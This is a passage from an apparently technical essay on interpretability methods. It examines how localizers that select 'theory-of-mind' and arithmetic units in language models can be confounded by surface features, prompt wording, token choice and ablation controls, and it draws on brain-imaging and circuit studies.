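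Research on circuits gives some reason to expect the stricter test to be harder to pass. Wu and colleagues report that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, even for the same task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses whether a circuit captures the intended concept or overfits misleading cues in one dataset. A random split cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the same cues appear on both sides.

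Jacoby and colleagues ran a test of the stricter kind in people. They used the belief and photograph stories to find each participant's ToM regions, then measured those regions while the participant watched *Partly Cloudy*, a short Pixar cartoon without dialogue. They compared scenes that lead viewers to think about a character's thoughts with scenes in which a character is in pain. The cartoon shares almost no surface features with the written stories. The regions' locations differed slightly between the two tasks, but Jacoby and colleagues found the results consistent enough to recommend both as localizers.

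### Why ten stories seemed enough in people

Neuroscientists had already asked whether the belief stories generalize. In *fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task*, Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2011) scanned 62 adults who read 20 belief stories and 20 photograph stories, twice as many of each as in the localizer that AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues used. They averaged the brain response to each story over all participants, then compared the 20 belief averages with the 20 photograph averages at every voxel, treating the stories as a sample. A localizer makes the same kind of comparison on a language model, except that it doesn't average over people.

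All the regions that researchers usually assign to the ToM network passed the analysis across stories. Six other areas, including the left temporal pole and part of the visual cortex, passed only the standard analysis across people. Dodell-Feder and colleagues suggest that a few unusual stories may have caused the responses in those six areas.

They also used 32 of the participants to define seven regions and the other 30 to measure them. The effect was strongest in the right temporo-parietal junction, the region most closely associated with ToM, with a t of 6.13 across stories, equivalent to a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. Ten stories of each kind would be plenty to detect a difference of that size, since the expected t would still be about 4.3. The effect was weakest in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, where the t was only 2.09. Ten stories of each kind would be too few there,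 because the expected t would fall to about 1.5.

Responses also varied widely between individual stories. Among the belief stories, the one about the borrowed high heels produced the strongest response in the right temporo-parietal junction. The weakest response, to a story about a colorblind man who put on a pink shirt instead of a white one, was below the response to a photograph story about a traffic camera. These differences were stable across participants. When the researchers repeatedly split them into two random groups, the region's responses to the belief stories correlated at 0.81 on average between the groups.

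Dodell-Feder and colleagues tried to explain the differences with 19 features of the stories, such as length, grammatical complexity and the number of people. In the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain, the best predictor was whether the story was about a belief or a photograph. In the precuneus, another ToM region, it was the number of people. They warn against reading much into this, because belief stories tend to have more people in them, and 40 stories are too few to separate the two explanations.

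Dodell-Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their item analysis supports conclusions about a population of stories only if the stories tested are a random sample from it, and that it is hard to say what population these stories represent. Few of them describe true beliefs, desires or emotions. The researchers suggest that future studies draw random passages from published short stories instead. But they found that a version with just five stories of each kind, chosen for the strong and weak responses they had evoked, produced reliable activation in two new participants.

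Five stories can be enough in a brain because researchers already know that the ToM network exists and roughly where it lies. Jacoby and colleagues searched only seven zones, which they took from a database of earlier brain imaging studies and from anatomy, and used the stories to locate a particular person's region within each zone. In one version of their analysis, a region also had to include at least ten adjoining voxels. Testing seven regions at the 5% level gives 0.35 false positives on average, compared with 6,550 for the units of Llama-3-8B.

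Agreement between participants also helps guard against some errors. If the same region responds in many people, noise in one person's scan is an unlikely explanation. An odd feature of the stories could still explain the response, because everyone read the same ones. The best protection against that is the many earlier studies that found the network with other materials, including cartoons and texts in other languages.

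A language model's units have no such history. They have no known anatomy to narrow the search and no counterparts in other models to confirm the result, so the ten stories are the only evidence for identifying them. Even in people, one task may not be enough. Spunt and Adolphs (2014), in *Validating the Why/How Contrast for Functional MRI Studies of Theory of Mind*, argue that the ToM network is an abstraction from many studies that mostly used different tasks, and that no single task can reliably measure it.

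## What else differs between the target and control prompts?

A larger stimulus set reduces noise, but it can't show which difference between the target and control prompts a unit responds to. The belief stories contain people and the photograph stories mostly don't. The hard sums contain longer numbers than the easy ones. A unit that responds to people or to long numbers can therefore be mistaken for a ToM unit or a mathematics unit.

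### Why a contrast can't separate things that always occur together

Suppose that a unit's activity on stimulus $i$ is a simple sum:

$$a_i = \beta + \tau T_i + \sigma S_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the unit's baseline activity and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. $T_i$ is 1 if the stimulus engages the capability and 0 if it doesn't, while $S_i$ measures a surface feature, such as the number of people in the story. The unit responds to the capability with strength $\tau$ and to the surface feature with strength $\sigma$. (In the earlier calculation about templates, the same letters stood for standard deviations.)

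The localizer compares the averages of the two sets. Apart from noise, the difference is

$$\bar{a}_T - \bar{a}_C = \tau + \sigma(\bar{S}_T - \bar{S}_C)$$

Suppose every target story mentions two people and no control story mentions any. A unit that responds only to the capability, with $\tau = 0.4$, shows a difference of 0.4, and so does a unit that responds only to people, with $\sigma = 0.2$ per person. Adding ten thousand more stories of the same kind would not distinguish the two units, because extra stories reduce only the noise.

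The two effects can also cancel. If a unit has $\tau = 0.4$ but responds negatively to people, with $\sigma = -0.2$, its expected difference is zero. The localizer would miss the unit even though it responds to the capability.

A researcher can do better if the surface feature varies within the sets. If some belief stories mention one person and others mention three, a regression can estimate how much each extra person adds and subtract that effect. The precision of the result depends on the correlation $r$ between the capability and the surface feature across all the stimuli:

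$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat{\tau}) = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1 - r^2)}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the number of stimuli in each set. With no correlation, ten stories per set give a certain precision. Matching it takes about 53 stories per set at a correlation of 0.9 and about 500 at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, no number is enough.

Regression also helps only with features that someone has measured. Dodell-Feder and colleagues measured 19 features of their 40 stories. A regression with all 19, the condition and a baseline has to estimate 21 numbers. Forty stories are barely enough for that, and the 20 stories that researchers have used on language models are too few.

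### What the belief stories contain

The two papers that describe the stories print six of them in full. Dodell-Feder and colleagues print the belief and photograph stories that produced the strongest and weakest responses in the right temporo-parietal junction. AlKhamissi and colleagues print one complete prompt of each kind. The counts below cover each story and the true/false statement that follows it. "Words for people" are names, pronouns that refer to people, and words such as "sister" and "family".

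| Story | Set | Words | Words for people | Words for mental states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed shoes | Belief | 43 | 8 | assuming |
| Colorblind man's shirt | Belief | 38 | 5 | can't tell |
| Game that ends after a family leaves | Belief | 48 | 5 | expecting, believing |
| Traffic camera | Photograph | 38 | 0 | none |
| Maps in a museum | Photograph | 32 | 0 | none |
| Old books about a country's economy | Photograph | 46 | 0 | none |

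The belief stories here are about four words longer on average, although six stories are too few to contradict the reported match in length across the full set. The difference in content is much clearer, since every belief story refers to people several times and none of the photograph stories mentions people.

Jamaa and colleagues say the photograph stories have no human agents, but they name the need to infer someone's mental state as the critical difference between the sets. Both descriptions are correct, so the contrast can't show whether a unit responds to the presence of people or to the need to infer a mental state. Neuroscientists recognized this problem early and required a ToM region to respond when people reason about someone's thoughts, not merely when a person appears in the story.

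One way to meet that requirement is to add control stories that describe people without requiring reasoning about their thoughts. *On Emergent Social World Models* includes such stories in one of its localizers. With equal numbers of belief stories, photograph stories and descriptions of people, the correlation between "involves a belief" and "mentions a person" falls from 1 to 0.5. A regression can then separate their effects with a modest number of stories.

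Dodell-Feder and colleagues worried that the ToM regions might respond to people or to linguistic features that come along with beliefs. Thirteen of their 19 features were linguistic, and they obtained most of these from a program that scores texts for difficulty and cohesion. One linguistic feature was the use of verbs such as "believe" and "want" followed by a whole clause. They also asked online volunteers to rate how much each story made them think about mental states, deception, social status and physical causes.

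None of the linguistic features predicted which stories a brain region responded to most strongly. This is fairly reassuring about the brain, but it doesn't carry over to language models. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so units that respond to whether a text is about a woman, a family or a map are directly useful to it, whether or not they also help it reason about minds.

Researchers could run the same analysis on a model's ToM units as on the brain regions. They would check whether each unit's response to individual belief stories rises with the number of names or pronouns, rather than comparing only the two averages. The ten-story localizer provides very few data points for this, so researchers would first have to write more stories in which those features vary.

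### How averaging carries wording into the score

For ToM and arithmetic, AlKhamissi et al. and Jamaa et al. averaged each unit's activity over all the tokens in a prompt, so a difference in vocabulary between the target and control prompts can easily affect a unit's t-value.

Besides the story, the standard ToM prompt contains 29 words of instructions and a few labels and answer options. Including these, words for people make up about 10% of the prompt with the shoes, 7% of the one with the shirt and 6% of the one with the game. A unit with an activity of 1 at every word for a person and 0 at every other word would therefore have an average activity between about 0.06 and 0.10 on these belief stories, and exactly 0 on the photograph stories.

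A difference of less than 0.1 can still produce a large t in Welch's t-test, because the variation between stories is even smaller. If ten belief stories varied as much as these three do, the unit's t would be about 11, far above the noise threshold of 2.55. A unit that only detected names and pronouns would therefore rank near the top of the list.

Real units also have other activity, which would add noise and lower that figure. But a name affects the tokens after it, because each block passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. A unit can therefore respond to the story being about a person at every token after the person first appears. Taking the value at the last token would avoid the word count but not this effect on later tokens.

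Averaging a unit's activity over the whole prompt can also make length a confound. Every prompt starts with the same instructions, so a unit's activity during them doesn't vary. But the instructions make up 39% of the shirt prompt and 35% of the longer game prompt. A unit that is active only during the instructions would therefore have a higher average on shorter prompts. If one set of stories were consistently longer than the other, this unit would appear selective for the shorter set even though it doesn't respond to the stories.

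The part of the prompt where reasoning matters most gets very little weight. The ToM prompt contains the story, the statement, the two options and then the correct answer, so the model never has to produce that answer, although it may predict it at the token just before. That token contributes roughly 1% of the average, and the wording of the other 99% can easily outweigh whatever the model does to work out what the character believes.

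The code that AlKhamissi and colleagues released can use either the average across tokens or the last token. It can also run the localizer on an untrained version of the model, so researchers could easily measure how much of the result comes from the wording alone. The published ToM and arithmetic results come from trained models only.

### What makes the hard sums hard

The confound in the arithmetic localizer is even more consistent. The hard problems use numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones use numbers from 1 to 20, so either number in a problem is enough to tell which set the problem belongs to, without any arithmetic.

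AlKhamissi and colleagues describe their version as verbal, but the examples they print use digits ("Solve 151 + 192?" and "Solve 7 + 15?"). These examples therefore differ in the number of digits rather than in the presence of the word "hundred". The two numbers in a hard problem have six digits in total, while those in an easy one have 3.1 on average.

How this affects the model depends on its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Llama-2 models split numbers into single digits, so digits make up about 56% of the tokens in the printed hard example and 42% in the easy one, counting the answers but not spaces or special markers. A unit that responds to any digit would have a higher average on the hard problem. Llama-3 models keep a number of up to three digits as one token, which removes most of this difference in length. But the hard and easy problems then use entirely different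 tokens for their numbers, and a unit can respond to one group more than the other.

There is good reason to expect units that do so. Researchers can accurately read the individual digits of a number from a language model's internal activity, and all but one of the numbers from 100 to 200 have a 1 in the hundreds place.

Difficulty, measured by whether an addition needs a carry, separates the two sets much less cleanly. The last digits are evenly spread in both ranges, so about 45% of the easy additions need a carry. About 70% of the hard ones do, because their second column can also produce one. Both printed examples need exactly one carry.

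In the brain version, according to AlKhamissi and colleagues, the easy sums have results below 10, so none require a carry. The version for language models made both conditions more complex, which introduced carrying into the easy condition.

For example, suppose that all the problems are additions, with 100 in each set, and that two units both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first unit's activity rises by 1 whenever a problem needs a carry, and the second's rises by 1 whenever a problem contains a three-digit number. The expected t is about 3.4 for the first unit and about 35 for the second. Ranking by t would therefore put the unit that responds to long numbers far above the unit that takes part in the calculation.

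Carrying is only one source of difficulty, and a model may not add the way people do on paper. The easy sums are also much more common in ordinary text, so a model may recall 7 + 15 = 22 but have to calculate 151 + 192. In that case, the contrast compares recall with calculation instead of easier calculation with harder calculation.

Number size might also explain why ablating the bottom units hurt MATH scores more than ablating the top ones in the experiments by Jamaa and colleagues. The units that prefer easy problems may actually be units for small numbers, which are common in questions about algebra, geometry and counting. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a researcher could check whether the damage is greater on MATH questions with smaller numbers.

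### Other mental work

Even when the wording is matched, a target story can require mental work that the control story doesn't and that isn't specific to the capability. In the equation, this work is another term that rises and falls with $T_i$.

The photograph stories already control for some of this work, such as keeping track of an outdated version of events. Dodell-Feder and colleagues consider them matched to the belief stories in general difficulty, logical complexity and the need to suppress a tempting answer.

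However, these judgments are about people, and they may not always hold even for people. When adults watched video versions of the two tasks, they answered questions about false beliefs faster on average than questions about matched photographs. The two kinds of story may also differ in difficulty for a language model, perhaps because text about people and their mistakes is more common than text about outdated maps. A researcher could easily check this by leaving the answers out of the prompts and comparing the model's accuracy on each kind.

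The belief stories may also require readers to track more people and things. In the story about the shoes, a reader has to follow Sarah, her sister, the shoes and two hiding places. The story about the traffic camera has one car, whose color and license plates change. A unit that helps track several entities would respond more to the story about the shoes, whether or not anyone in it has a false belief.

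*On Emergent Social World Models* provides some evidence on this. The researchers ablated the units selected by their ToM localizers and gave the models other tests, including one of entity tracking, which requires following the state of things through a text. Ablating the units selected by the belief and economic game localizers hurt entity tracking about as much as it hurt ToM. It affected the other tests, such as reasoning by analogy, less consistently.

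This result has two possible explanations. ToM questions may depend on entity tracking, since working out where Sarah expects her shoes to be requires remembering where she left them. The researchers favor this explanation. But the localizer may also have selected entity-tracking units because its target stories involve more entities, in which case the units are mislabeled as "ToM units".

The localizer based on economic games leaves fewer possible differences, because its target and control prompts share the same story. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro, and Ben frowns and rejects it. The target prompt asks what Ben believes about the offer, and the control prompt asks how much money he will have. The story's people, events and wording therefore can't explain a difference in how units respond to the two prompts.

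The last lines still differ. The target prompt contains the word "believes", and the control prompt asks about an amount of money. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activity during the shared story is identical in both prompts. Averaging over tokens would therefore be a poor choice, and the researchers used the last token before the answer instead.

The control question also requires entity tracking, because the model has to work out where the money ends up. Entity tracking could still be a confound, since the researchers ranked units by the absolute size of their t-values, and a unit that responded more to the control question could therefore count as part of the "ToM network". Some of the selected units may track money instead of beliefs. Ablating the units with positive t-values separately from those with negative t-values would show which ones entity tracking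 depends on.

A closely matched control prompt can also engage ToM. A reader may think about what Ben believes because he frowns, whatever question follows. If the model does the same, the subtraction removes part of the ToM response the researcher is looking for. The photograph stories avoid this by leaving people out, but that also makes them an imperfect match in other respects.

### The objection to cognitive subtraction

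So far, we have treated the effects in the equation as additive. The corresponding assumption about the mind, which neuroscientists call "pure insertion," is that a task can gain one mental process without changing the others. Subtracting the control condition from the target condition isolates the extra process only if this assumption holds.

Karl Friston and colleagues attacked this assumption in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* (1996). They argued that mental processes interact, so adding one can change what the brain does for the rest. In the equation, an interaction adds a term:

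$$a_i = \beta + \tau T_i + \sigma S_i + \iota T_i S_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Now suppose a researcher matches the two sets by giving every story the same value $s$ of the surface feature. The difference between the averages is then $\tau + \iota s$, so the surface feature still affects the result even though it doesn't differ between the sets. For example, a unit might respond strongly to beliefs in stories with two people and hardly at all in stories with one.

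This objection applies to language models at least as much as to brains. A transformer repeatedly rescales its list of numbers according to their overall size, so adding anything to those numbers changes how the next step processes everything else. Nothing in the architecture makes the effect of a belief independent of the effect of a name. Designs that vary the two separately can measure their interaction, which a single contrast can't do.

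Rebecca Saxe, Matthew Brett and Nancy Kanwisher defended localizers in *Divide and conquer* (2006). On their account, a localizer has to find the corresponding region in each person so that further experiments can study it, but it doesn't have to prove what the region does. An imperfect contrast can still locate the region well.

AlKhamissi and colleagues see a similar advantage in using localizers on language models, because choosing units independently of the main experiment makes models easier to compare. This is a fair defense of their procedure, but it doesn't justify calling the units "ToM units" before later experiments have supported the name. Jamaa and colleagues ran such experiments, and the results mostly did not support the name.

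The defense is also stronger for brains. A contrast that mixes beliefs with people can still locate the right patch of cortex, and researchers can confirm this if other theory-of-mind tasks activate the same patch. No earlier studies confirm the top 1% of a model's units, so a contrast that mixes beliefs with people selects a set of units that mixes them too.

### Testing whether units follow the surface

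The language localizer shows how researchers can deal with a confound by varying it. According to *Functional Localization*, a guide from EvLab, the laboratory that developed this localizer, the contrast works about equally well whether people read or listen, and with several sets of materials. Similar contrasts also work, such as sentences against lists of words, or ordinary speech against foreign or backwards speech.

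Each of these contrasts has its own surface differences, such as the odd sounds in backwards speech or the misspellings in written non-words. If the same brain regions respond in all of them, the best explanation is what the contrasts share, which is language the person can understand. In the equation, $\tau$ stays the same across contrasts while the surface term changes.

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied part of this approach to language models. Their sentences and non-word strings both have 12 items, but tokenizers break unfamiliar strings into more pieces, so the researchers cut every sequence to at most 12 tokens. This matches the length but can't match the vocabulary, since real and invented words consist of different tokens. A unit that responds to familiar words would therefore look like a language unit.

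Their test of the language units on new material therefore included four kinds of text: ordinary sentences, scrambled real words, sentences with invented content words, and scrambled invented words. This design separates familiar vocabulary from grammatical structure. Ordinary sentences produced more activity in the language units than scrambled real words did, so familiar vocabulary alone doesn't explain the units' response. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

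A similar test of ToM units could use stories with and without people, each with and without an outdated belief or record. Stories with a belief but no people are hard to write, although an animal or a robot could hold the belief. For arithmetic, the researcher could use long numbers in easy problems, such as 100 + 100, and short numbers in harder ones, such as 17 × 13.

A convincing pattern in one set of texts may not hold in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences within one collection of text often seemed to share a simple theme, but its top sentences in another collection could suggest a different one.

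Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this illusion partly to how BERT arranges its internal activity and partly to the fact that each common text dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They recommended testing any interpretation of a neuron on several datasets. They looked at the strongest responses, whereas a localizer contrasts two sets of prompts. But a localizer with ten stories about beliefs and ten about photographs covers a far narrower range of English than any of their datasets did.

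## Do the selected units change when the prompts are reworded?

Wording can affect a localizer even when it is the same in the target and control sets. For example, the theory-of-mind (ToM) prompts that AlKhamissi and colleagues used all include an instruction to press button 1 for "true" and button 2 for "false". If deleting that instruction changed which units the localizer selected, the selection would partly reflect how the question was asked.

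The subtraction cancels the effect of wording that both sets share, unless that wording interacts with the capability, a problem that Friston and colleagues raised. For example, a unit might respond to beliefs only in prompts that mention the buttons. The localizer would select it along with units that respond to beliefs in any wording, and only rewording the prompts would distinguish them.

### Why a unit's activity may change

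| Change | Example | Why activity may change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The rain stopped" becomes "It stopped raining" | The model receives different tokens in a different order |
| Instruction | The sentence about buttons disappears | Every later token can take in information from the instruction |
| Answer format | True/false becomes a rating from 1 to 5 | The model has to prepare a different kind of next token |
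| Digits or words | 7 + 15 becomes "seven plus fifteen" | The numbers become different tokens, and often more of them |
| Order of options | "False" comes before "True" | The model finds each option in a different position |
| Language | English becomes Russian | Almost all the tokens change, and so does the grammar |

Some of these changes also affect how the two sets differ. Writing the arithmetic problems in words, for example, would replace a contrast in digits with a contrast in length, because "one hundred fifty-one plus one hundred ninety-two" is much longer than "seven plus fifteen".

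Researchers have long known that format affects a model's answers. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The same units can produce different answers, so finding out whether the model used different units for the two questions requires comparing the units themselves.

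### How much overlap to expect

The Jaccard index that Méloux and colleagues used for circuits can also measure the overlap of two selected sets of units, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two random lists of 1,310 units from the 131,072 in Llama-3-8B share about 13 units on average and together contain about 2,607 different units, so J is about 0.005. In general, if each list contains a share $p$ of all units, the chance level of J is about $p/(2-p)$.

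Some studies instead report the share $o$ of one list that also appears in the other. For lists of equal length, $J = o/(2-o)$, so two lists that share half their units have a J of only 0.33.

Exceeding 0.005 is a very weak test. Suppose two wordings both select units at random from the same 10% of the model, perhaps because both affect its last few blocks. J would then be about 0.05, ten times the chance level, even though the selections match only in rough location.

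The overlap between two samples of stimuli with the same wording is a more useful comparison. In the earlier example, 1% of units were genuine, and the localizer with ten stories per set found about 290 of them. Two independent ten-story samples would each select 1,310 units but share only about 72, for a J of about 0.03. With a hundred stories per set, they would share about 1,250, for a J of about 0.91. The ten-story localizer may therefore be too noisy to detect an effect of wording, because the units it selects could change almost completely even if the wording stayed the same.

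### A test of rewording

To test a localizer, a researcher would word each stimulus in several ways without changing the facts or the correct answer. Selecting units from two wordings of the same stories isn't enough, because both versions would share any oddities in the plots, and the localizer could select the same units again because of them.

The researcher should therefore split the stories into two halves and make two comparisons. The first compares the units selected with each half in the same wording, which shows how much the list changes when only the stories change. The second compares one half in the original wording with the other half in a new wording. If the lists overlap clearly less in the second comparison, the wording affects which units are selected.

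The researcher would then ablate the units selected with each wording and test the model on questions in every wording. If two sets of units overlap little but ablating either one reduces performance similarly in every wording, they may be interchangeable parts of the same mechanism. If ablating each set mainly reduces performance in the wording used to select it, calling either set "the ToM units" would be misleading.

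A stable list could still be wrong, because paraphrased belief stories are still about people, so a unit that responds to people would remain on the list. Stability also doesn't guarantee that the units matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* tested how consistently a localizer selected the same units for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, and found no significant relationship between that consistency and the damage from ablating the units.

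### Circuits under rewording

Most of the direct evidence on rewording comes from studies of circuits. Several of them use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of a network contributes to the change in its answer between two versions of a problem. The parts are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

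Wu and colleagues found the largest changes. They took 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, written in several templates, and identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Noise alone can't explain this pattern, since it would also have reduced the overlap within each group. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

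The difference can also affect interventions. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular verbs when Wu and colleagues applied it to another prompt.

Feldhus and colleagues tested milder changes in two larger models. They traced the circuits the models use to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, how similar two sentences are, and whether one sentence follows from another. They then changed the prompts in two steps. The first reworded the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The second also rephrased the question more freely and renamed labels, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table gives the percentage Jaccard overlap with the original circuit for the 200 most important connections and for the heads and layers they join.

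| Model and task | Connections: instruction reworded | Connections: labels renamed too | Heads and layers: instruction reworded | Heads and layers: labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 73 | 56 | 82 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 67 | 42 | 80 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 75 | 52 | 86 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 55 | 42 | 74 | 58 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 54 | 50 | 62 | 59 |
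| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 54 | 44 | 72 | 58 |

Random sets of connections overlap by at most 5%, so much of each circuit stays the same under both changes. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data, since circuits found from two halves of the data overlap by 65–80%. This conclusion fits Qwen2.5-7B better than Gemma-3-12B, whose overlaps are lower. The 65–80% benchmark is also uncertain, because their separate test with the top 100 connections gives an overlap of only 35% between halves for Gemma-3-12B on grammar.

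The two comparisons also differ in their examples. The reworded prompts appear to use the same examples as the originals, while the two halves contain different and fewer examples. Both differences lower the overlap between halves, so an equal overlap between the original and reworded prompts doesn't show that rewording has no effect.

Renaming the labels reduces the overlap of connections to 42–56%, while circuits for different judgment tasks overlap by 24–49%. At worst, changing a few labels and rephrasing the question alters the circuit about as much as giving the model a different task.

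Changing the answer format can also change which units are selected. Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuits for rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5 and for giving a categorical verdict on it. Of the 17 attention heads they analyzed in Gemma-3-12B, 3 took part in both tasks, 9 only in the rating and 5 only in the verdict. They interpret the shared part of the circuits as judging the grammar and the rest as producing a particular kind of answer. A localizer that uses only one answer format can't separate these two functions.

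Wu and colleagues may have found a much greater change because their templates changed the sentences that the model had to complete, while Feldhus and colleagues left the judged sentences alone. The models also differed greatly in size, and Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts instead of averages over many prompts.

Some of the change under rewording may come from errors in the method. In *Query Circuits* (2025), a circuit identified from a question sometimes failed to reproduce the model's performance on that question, while a circuit identified from a paraphrase succeeded. The paper attributes this partly to noise in the gradients. Méloux and colleagues tested paraphrases along with other changes, and found that circuits were unstable under nearly all the changes they tested.

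But a model may also actually process different versions of a task differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) treats consistency across subtasks as a property of the model that can be used to assess it. On this view, a localizer may be working correctly when its list of units changes with the wording, and it would be a mistake to expect a single list.

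### From circuits to units

A circuit can stay the same when the prompts are reworded while the important units within it change. A feed-forward layer in Llama-3-8B outputs 4,096 numbers at each token, and a circuit can include that layer under every wording even if different numbers carry the relevant information for different wordings.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much this level of detail matters. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, in six tasks and five models, and looked for parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. These recurring parts made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit when the parts were whole heads and layers, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons inside the feed-forward layers. Li and Subramani varied the examples rather than the wording, and their neurons are not the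 block outputs that localizers usually select from, but their results are still a good reason not to assume that units are as stable as larger components.

Franco (2026) similarly reports in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that models used the same components in different languages to work out which of two people receives an object, but that the signals passing between those components were often specific to one language.

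Localizer lists can be far more stable than single-example circuits, because a localizer averages over many stimuli. In the study of syntactic agreement, the researchers selected the top 1% of units twice for each phenomenon, using 500 sentence pairs each time. The two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units (a J of 0.46 to 0.91). When they assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random, the lists shared 1.03%, almost exactly the overlap expected by chance.

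That study also comes closest to testing the effect of a localizer's wording. Two of its phenomena involve the same rule, that a word such as "this" or "these" must match its noun. The researchers' materials break the rule by changing the noun in one and the word before it in the other. The lists of units selected for the two phenomena overlapped by 86%, so the localizer was responding to more than one kind of edit.

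The researchers also compared units selected with different collections of sentences about subject-verb agreement and another grammatical pattern. The collections differed in sentence length and in how their creators wrote them, but the units still overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. One collection had only 40 pairs, and the units selected with its two halves overlapped less with each other than the units from the full collection did with those from the main one. A small stimulus set can therefore hide an effect of wording, because the overlap is low even within one collection.

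Translation had a much larger effect. The researchers selected units in Gemma-3-4B for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Languages with similar grammar tended to share more units, but they often share vocabulary too, so grammar alone may not explain the overlap.

No comparable test seems to exist for the ToM and arithmetic localizers. AlKhamissi and colleagues used one prompt wording for each, and Jamaa and colleagues kept the same stimuli, so neither study shows whether the same units would be selected if the prompts were paraphrased, the answer format changed, or the numbers written as words. The circuit studies can't answer this either, because they select parts by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by a difference in average activity.

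For the same reason, they provide little evidence about steering vectors, which researchers often calculate by subtracting the average activity on one set of prompts from the average on another. A steering vector can use every unit instead of only the top 1%, so small changes in rank matter less, but rewording the prompts could still change the averages.

### Which token the activity comes from

The effect of rewording also depends on whether researchers average activity over the whole prompt, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did for theory of mind and arithmetic, or use only the activity at the last token, as they did for language.

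When the instruction comes first, averaging partly protects the ranking of units from changes in the instruction's length. A longer instruction makes the story a smaller part of the average, but if the stories have equal lengths, it shrinks the difference between the sets and the variation within them by the same factor, so t stays the same. The instruction can then change the ranking only by changing how the model processes the story. Rewording the story has a more direct effect, because every changed word enters the average.

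The ToM prompts that AlKhamissi and colleagues print end with the correct answer, which is "False" for the belief story and "True" for the photograph story. Measuring activity at the last token would therefore partly compare these two words. If eight of the ten belief stories and two of the ten photograph stories ended in "False", a unit that responded only to that word would have a t of about 3.2, enough to put it in the top 1% in the earlier noise example. The arithmetic prompts have a similar problem, since a last-token measurement would compare answers such as 343 and 22.

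*On Emergent Social World Models* avoids this by using the last token before the answer, but activity there can still reflect the answer the model is about to give. When Feldhus and colleagues examined Gemma-3-12B near the end of its rating prompts, they found many features that signaled an upcoming number. These were active on every prompt, so they would largely cancel in a contrast between two sets of prompts. Other features varied with the rating and would not cancel if one set called for higher ratings than the other. A localizer could then select units that prepare a particular answer, and it could select different ones under a new answer format even if the model reasoned about the stories in the same way.

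A researcher can check for this by balancing the correct answers within each set and selecting units at both positions. If the two lists of units differ much more than lists from two stimulus samples measured at the same position, the choice of token is affecting which units are selected.

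## Is the stimulus set to blame, or another part of the method?

Narrow stimuli are only one possible reason ablating the ToM and arithmetic units did so little. The experiments also depended on which units served as controls, where in the network the researchers looked, and how they ranked units, switched them off and scored the answers. A fault in any of these could produce the same failures, and a broader stimulus set would fix only some of them.

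### The "bottom" units

As a control, Jamaa and colleagues ablated the units with the lowest t-values. These units respond more strongly to the control stimuli, so they are not uninvolved. In their own appendix, Jamaa and colleagues distinguish such units from those that respond similarly to both stimulus sets.

Ranking units by signed t causes another problem, because the sign of a unit in a block's output is arbitrary in Llama, Qwen and similar models. Flipping it, along with the sign of every weight that writes to or reads from that unit, leaves the model's answers unchanged. A unit that moves from 0 to −3 when a story involves a belief therefore carries as much information as one that moves from 0 to +3, but it ranks at the bottom instead of the top.

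If the released code uses raw values, as the published formula does, then units that respond to beliefs should be about equally common at both ends of the ranking. Comparing the top with the bottom would reveal little, and ablating the top 1% would leave about half of the responsive units in place. The study of syntactic agreement avoided this by taking the absolute value of each unit's activity before the test.

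The result on MATH doesn't fit this account well. Ablating the bottom units did significantly more damage there, and we wouldn't expect separately trained models to have their more important units at the same end. Either the difference was a coincidence, or the code removes the signs first, in which case the bottom units really are more active on easy arithmetic.

*On Emergent Social World Models* uses a better control group, which consists of the non-significant units with the smallest absolute t-values, matched in number to the ToM units. But this group could still include units necessary for processing both stimulus sets, such as units that track objects.

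A poor choice of bottom units can't explain the main failure, because Jamaa and colleagues also compared the top units with random ones and found no significantly larger drop for the top units.

### What zeroing does to a unit

The ranking and the ablation depend on different properties of a unit. Adding 10 to a unit's activity on every stimulus would leave its t unchanged, because t depends only on differences, but zeroing the unit would then change its activity by 10 more than before.

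Let $a$ be a unit's activity on a belief story and $g$ the gradient, which is how much the score of the correct answer rises for each unit of extra activity. For small changes, the score falls by approximately

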